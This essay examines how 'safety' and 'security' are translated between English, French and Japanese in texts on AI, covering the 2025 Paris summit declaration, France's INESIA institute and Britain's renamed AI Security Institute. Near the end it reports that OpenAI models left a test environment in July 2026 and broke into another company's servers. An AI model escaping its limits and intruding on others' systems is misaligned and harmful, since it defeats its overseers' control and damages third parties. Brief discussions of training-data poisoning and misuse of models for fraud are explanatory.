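The English text of the AI Action Summit's declaration (2025) calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". There are two French versions. The Élysée, the French president's office, published *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) under the summit's French name, Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle. This version ends with a note that it is a translation from English. The Canadian prime minister's office released the other, *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The table lists every use of "safe", "secure" and "safety" in the English text, which does not contain the noun "security".

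| Paragraph | English | Élysée's French | Canadian French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe | *sûre* | *sûre* |
| 2 | secure | *sécurisée* | no separate word |
| 3 | safe | *sûre* | *sûre* |
| 3 | secure | *sécurisée* | *sécuritaire* |
| 4 | questions of safety | *questions de sécurité* | *questions de sécurité* |
| 5 | Trust and Safety | *la confiance et la sécurité* | *la confiance et la sécurité* |
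| 5 | Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit | *sommet de Bletchley Park sur la sécurité de l'IA* (with "Bletchley" misspelt) | *sommet de Bletchley Park sur la sécurité de l'IA* |
| 5 | cooperation on AI safety | *coopération internationale en matière de sécurité de l'IA* | *coopération internationale en matière de sécurité de l'IA* |

The Élysée's translators used *sûre* for "safe" and *sécurisée* for "secure", but translated the noun "safety" as *sécurité* all four times. A French reader who tries to match the adjectives with the nouns will be misled, because *sécurisée* ("secure") looks like the adjective for *sécurité* ("safety").

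The declaration uses *sécurité* for "safety", where nuclear usage would have *sûreté*. This fits both aviation usage and the practice of using *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security". Those two usages differ only in how they translate "security", a word the translators never had to translate.

Both French versions call the 2023 "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park a summit on *la sécurité de l'IA*. The French edition of the international scientific report, published the month before these versions, has *sûreté* in its title. Readers following the subject in French in early 2025 therefore saw "safety" translated in two different ways within a few weeks.

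The phrase *questions de sécurité* in paragraph 4 is the easiest to misread. A reader could easily take it to mean international security, because it begins a list that also covers sustainable development, innovation and international law, including humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. A footnote in the Élysée's version limits the declaration to civilian uses of AI, which makes the military reading unlikely, but the phrase could still be taken to mean protection against terrorism or hacking.

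The Canadian version preserves less of the English meaning. In paragraph 2, AI is to be ethical, *sûre* and trustworthy, with no separate word for "secure". Either somebody left the word out or the translator thought *sûre* covered both. Paragraph 3 uses *sûre, sécuritaire*. Because *sécuritaire* usually means "safe" in Québec, Canadian readers may see two words for "safe" and none for "secure".

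The two French texts are not independent translations, so their agreement on *sécurité* is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Whole sentences are identical, and the Canadian text translates the English clause about promoting an international discussion on AI and the environment twice, first in its own wording and immediately afterwards in the Élysée's. Somebody in Canada probably revised the Élysée's text, changing *droits de l'Homme* to *droits de la personne*, the usual Canadian term for human rights, but keeping *sécurité*.

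### INESIA's remit

Ten days before the summit, on 31 January 2025, the French government launched INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. It brings together four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for digital science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing;
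- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation.

INESIA has no legal personality, as Inria explains in an interview, *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. Inria had already worked with the other three bodies for more than a year. The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate general for enterprise (DGE) steer the institute.

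INESIA's members do work that English would divide between "safety" and "security". ANSSI defends computer systems against attackers. LNE tests whether products work as they should, and by February 2025 it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, including language software and robots.

In its English announcement, LNE (2025) lists INESIA's three missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, "securing advanced models" and supporting regulation. The French government's AI strategy of February 2025 describes them differently, at least in the trade agency JETRO's Japanese translation, *フランスを AI 大国に* (2025) ("Making France an AI power"). The translation lists the missions as analysing systemic risks in the field of national security, helping to implement AI regulation, and evaluating the performance and operational safety of models.

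Regulation is the only mission that matches closely between LNE's list and JETRO's. "Securing advanced models" sounds like protecting them from theft, while analysing systemic risks to national security sounds like studying what the models could do to a country. An English reader and a Japanese reader could form quite different ideas of the institute's work. "Reliability" in LNE's list corresponds to "operational safety" in JETRO's, although a reliable system can still be dangerous.

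More recent descriptions do not settle the balance between safety and security. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria has started a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the *sécurité* and *fiabilité* (reliability) of increasingly complex AI systems. The notice does not connect the programme with INESIA, but the notice's subtitle pairs *évaluation* with *sécurité*, as the institute's name does. On 7 December, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported the first publications of France's national institute. It presented *sécurité de l'IA* as a field in which France hopes to have influence despite being far behind the United States and China in building models.

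### INESIA's name in translation

LNE calls INESIA the "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security" in English, and Inria also uses "Security". Both place it in the international network of AI Safety Institutes, so an English speaker may wonder why a security institute belongs to a safety network. The French name avoids this mismatch because *sécurité* can mean either.

Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad, used several translations on one page, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The title uses the verb "secure", the opening paragraph describes an institute for assessing "the security of artificial intelligence", and a later paragraph refers to "the evaluation and safety of AI". The page does not explain the change, so a student reading it cannot tell whether safety and security are separate parts of the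 institute's work.

LNE says France joined the network to promote "safety, inclusivity and trust in AI", while Campus France gives the aim as "security, inclusiveness and trust in AI". The difference is probably a mistranslation, since the phrases accompany nearly the same list of countries and very likely come from the same French sentence. "Safety" is the better translation because the partners are AI Safety Institutes. Campus France's page also cites the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, whose theme was "safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

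JETRO translated the *sécurité* in INESIA's name as 安全, the ordinary Japanese word for safety. It translated the same word in ANSSI's full name as セキュリティー, borrowed from the English "security". The translator evidently thought *sécurité* had different meanings in the two names. But 安全 isn't an exact match for "safety", because it is part of the Japanese term for national security, and JETRO also uses it when describing how ANSSI helps to protect AI systems.

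The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle set out the French strategy in *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). In the foreword, François Bayrou, then prime minister, presents INESIA as a way to create trust and as the first institute of its kind in Europe. That trust could depend on preventing accidents, keeping out attackers, or both.

Defenders of the name can reply that INESIA needs a word that covers all its work, since it includes both ANSSI and LNE and answers to both a defence secretariat and an economic directorate. *Sûreté* would have suggested only part of that work, and readers from nuclear power and aviation would have disagreed about which part. French law already uses *sécurité nucléaire* to cover both accidents and attacks.

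This is a good defence of the French name, but it doesn't help translators into English. "Safety and security" would be longer but closer to the remit, because "security" alone leaves out the reliability tests and "safety" alone leaves out the national security work.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted the new name to show a focus on national security and crime, and English readers could see this change of emphasis from the one word that changed.

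The difference between the British institute's old and new names, AI Safety Institute and AI Security Institute, can disappear in French, because a phrase such as CeSIA's *institut britannique de sécurité de l'IA* fits both. A journalist who translated both names this way would give the institute the same name before and after the change. The English initials don't help, since both names shorten to AISI.

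Using two nouns lets French show the change from "safety" to "security" in the institute's name, but their order depends on the convention. Under nuclear usage, the *institut de sûreté* became an *institut de sécurité*, while aviation usage reverses the two nouns. Both versions are correct under their own conventions, but somebody who read them in two newspapers would think that one had made a mistake. The simplest remedy is to keep the English names and briefly explain the change.

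### Whether context is enough

People who use *sécurité* for both meanings rely on context to show which one they intend, and it often does. In its report on its work in 2025, ANSSI (2026) lists sharing expertise in *sureté numérique* (spelt without the circumflex) among its missions. The term almost certainly means digital security there, because the missions listed around it concern cyberattacks and cybersecurity. A reader who went by the noun alone might expect advice on software faults, since the same agency uses *sûreté de fonctionnement* for failures without an attacker.

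Headlines are much less help in telling whether *sécurité* means safety or security. A few days before a meeting at the Élysée on 9 November 2026, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) announced that President Macron had invited AI practitioners, researchers and business people. Intelligence Online covers espionage, so its subscribers might well assume that the meeting was about spies and hackers, but the guest list would suit a discussion of safety equally well.

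Neighbouring words can also support either meaning of *sécurité*. LaLIST puts *sécurité* next to *fiabilité*, and some readers will take the pair to mean safe and reliable systems. Others, especially those who know ANSSI's definition, may assume that *fiabilité* covers faults and *sécurité* covers attacks.

The clearest evidence of an actual error in texts about AI is Campus France's use of "security" for the aim of a safety network. CeSIA also got the British institute's English name wrong, possibly because of the same confusion, though the writer could simply have forgotten that the name had changed. Canada's French declaration loses some meaning by leaving out "secure", but this may have been an oversight unrelated to the choice of noun.

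The other examples show only that confusion is possible. There is no evidence that a subscriber misunderstood Intelligence Online's headline, or that a delegate in Paris took *questions de sécurité* to mean military matters. "Security" in INESIA's English name isn't clearly an error either, since the institute does national security work. The documented mistakes are small, and none is known to have changed a decision. But people make them when translating from French into English, where an argument that relies on French context is weakest.

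### Whether an attacker is the right dividing line

Using both *sûreté* and *sécurité* requires a rule for telling them apart. ANSSI distinguishes them by whether a malicious attacker is involved, and corporate users of *sûreté* make much the same distinction with the nouns reversed. The distinction can therefore be judged separately from the choice of words. For simplicity, the examples below follow nuclear usage, in which *sûreté* means safety.

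Hallucinations are easy to classify. If a chatbot invents a court ruling and a lawyer cites it, the failure is one of *sûreté* because nobody has attacked anything.

Poisoning training data is deliberate, so it is a problem of *sécurité*, but in practice it may be hard to find out how false data got there. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug because it learned from false web pages. The failure is one of *sécurité* if a criminal planted the pages, but one of *sûreté* if a typist misplaced a decimal point. The patient is in the same danger either way, and the developer doesn't know which word to use until somebody traces the pages.

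Supporters of separating attacks from accidents can answer that the cause affects the remedy. Checking and correcting the data may be enough to fix a typing error. But a criminal will notice the correction and try something else, so the developer also has to control who can alter the data and watch for new attempts. Engineers therefore have good reason to make the distinction, even if a journalist reporting on the wrong doses can't yet tell which caused them.

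Misuse is harder because the attacker uses the AI system as a tool against someone else. When a criminal uses a language model to write a convincing fraudulent email, the model's developer has a problem with its safeguards, and the bank that receives the email has an ordinary cybersecurity problem. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's computer emergency response team, covers both the threats posed by generative AI systems and the threats to them in one overview. It notes that defenders use language models to improve cybersecurity and that attackers misuse them to improve their attacks.

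It makes sense for a cybersecurity team to study both together. But the same approach would not cover someone who asks a model for help with a poison, because no computer is attacked. The attacker test can't classify misuse until it specifies who or what the target is.

In July 2026, models from the American company OpenAI left a test environment and broke into another company's servers. The intrusion was a matter of *sécurité* for that company by any computing definition. The models had also escaped the limits that people at OpenAI set for them, which AI safety researchers would call a loss of control. No human attacker directed the break-in, so whether it counts as *sécurité* under ANSSI's test depends on whether a model can be considered an attacker with malicious intent.

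French coverage reflects this uncertainty. CEA, the public research body that began as France's atomic energy commission, tagged its article *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* ("Are large language models hackers too?", 2026) under cybersecurity. CEA knows the nuclear distinction well, since its website has a page called *Sûreté - Sécurité*. But cybersecurity is the expected tag for a break-in, so it is little evidence of how CEA would classify the loss of control.

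Supporters of using a single word can point out that *incident de sécurité* describes the whole episode without deciding what the models intended. But using both nouns could be more precise, if each applies to one part of the event. A failure of *sûreté* at OpenAI led to a breach of *sécurité* at the other company, much as in ANSSI's firewall example. The attacker test doesn't clearly place the whole incident in one category, but it is more useful for identifying what failed at each company.
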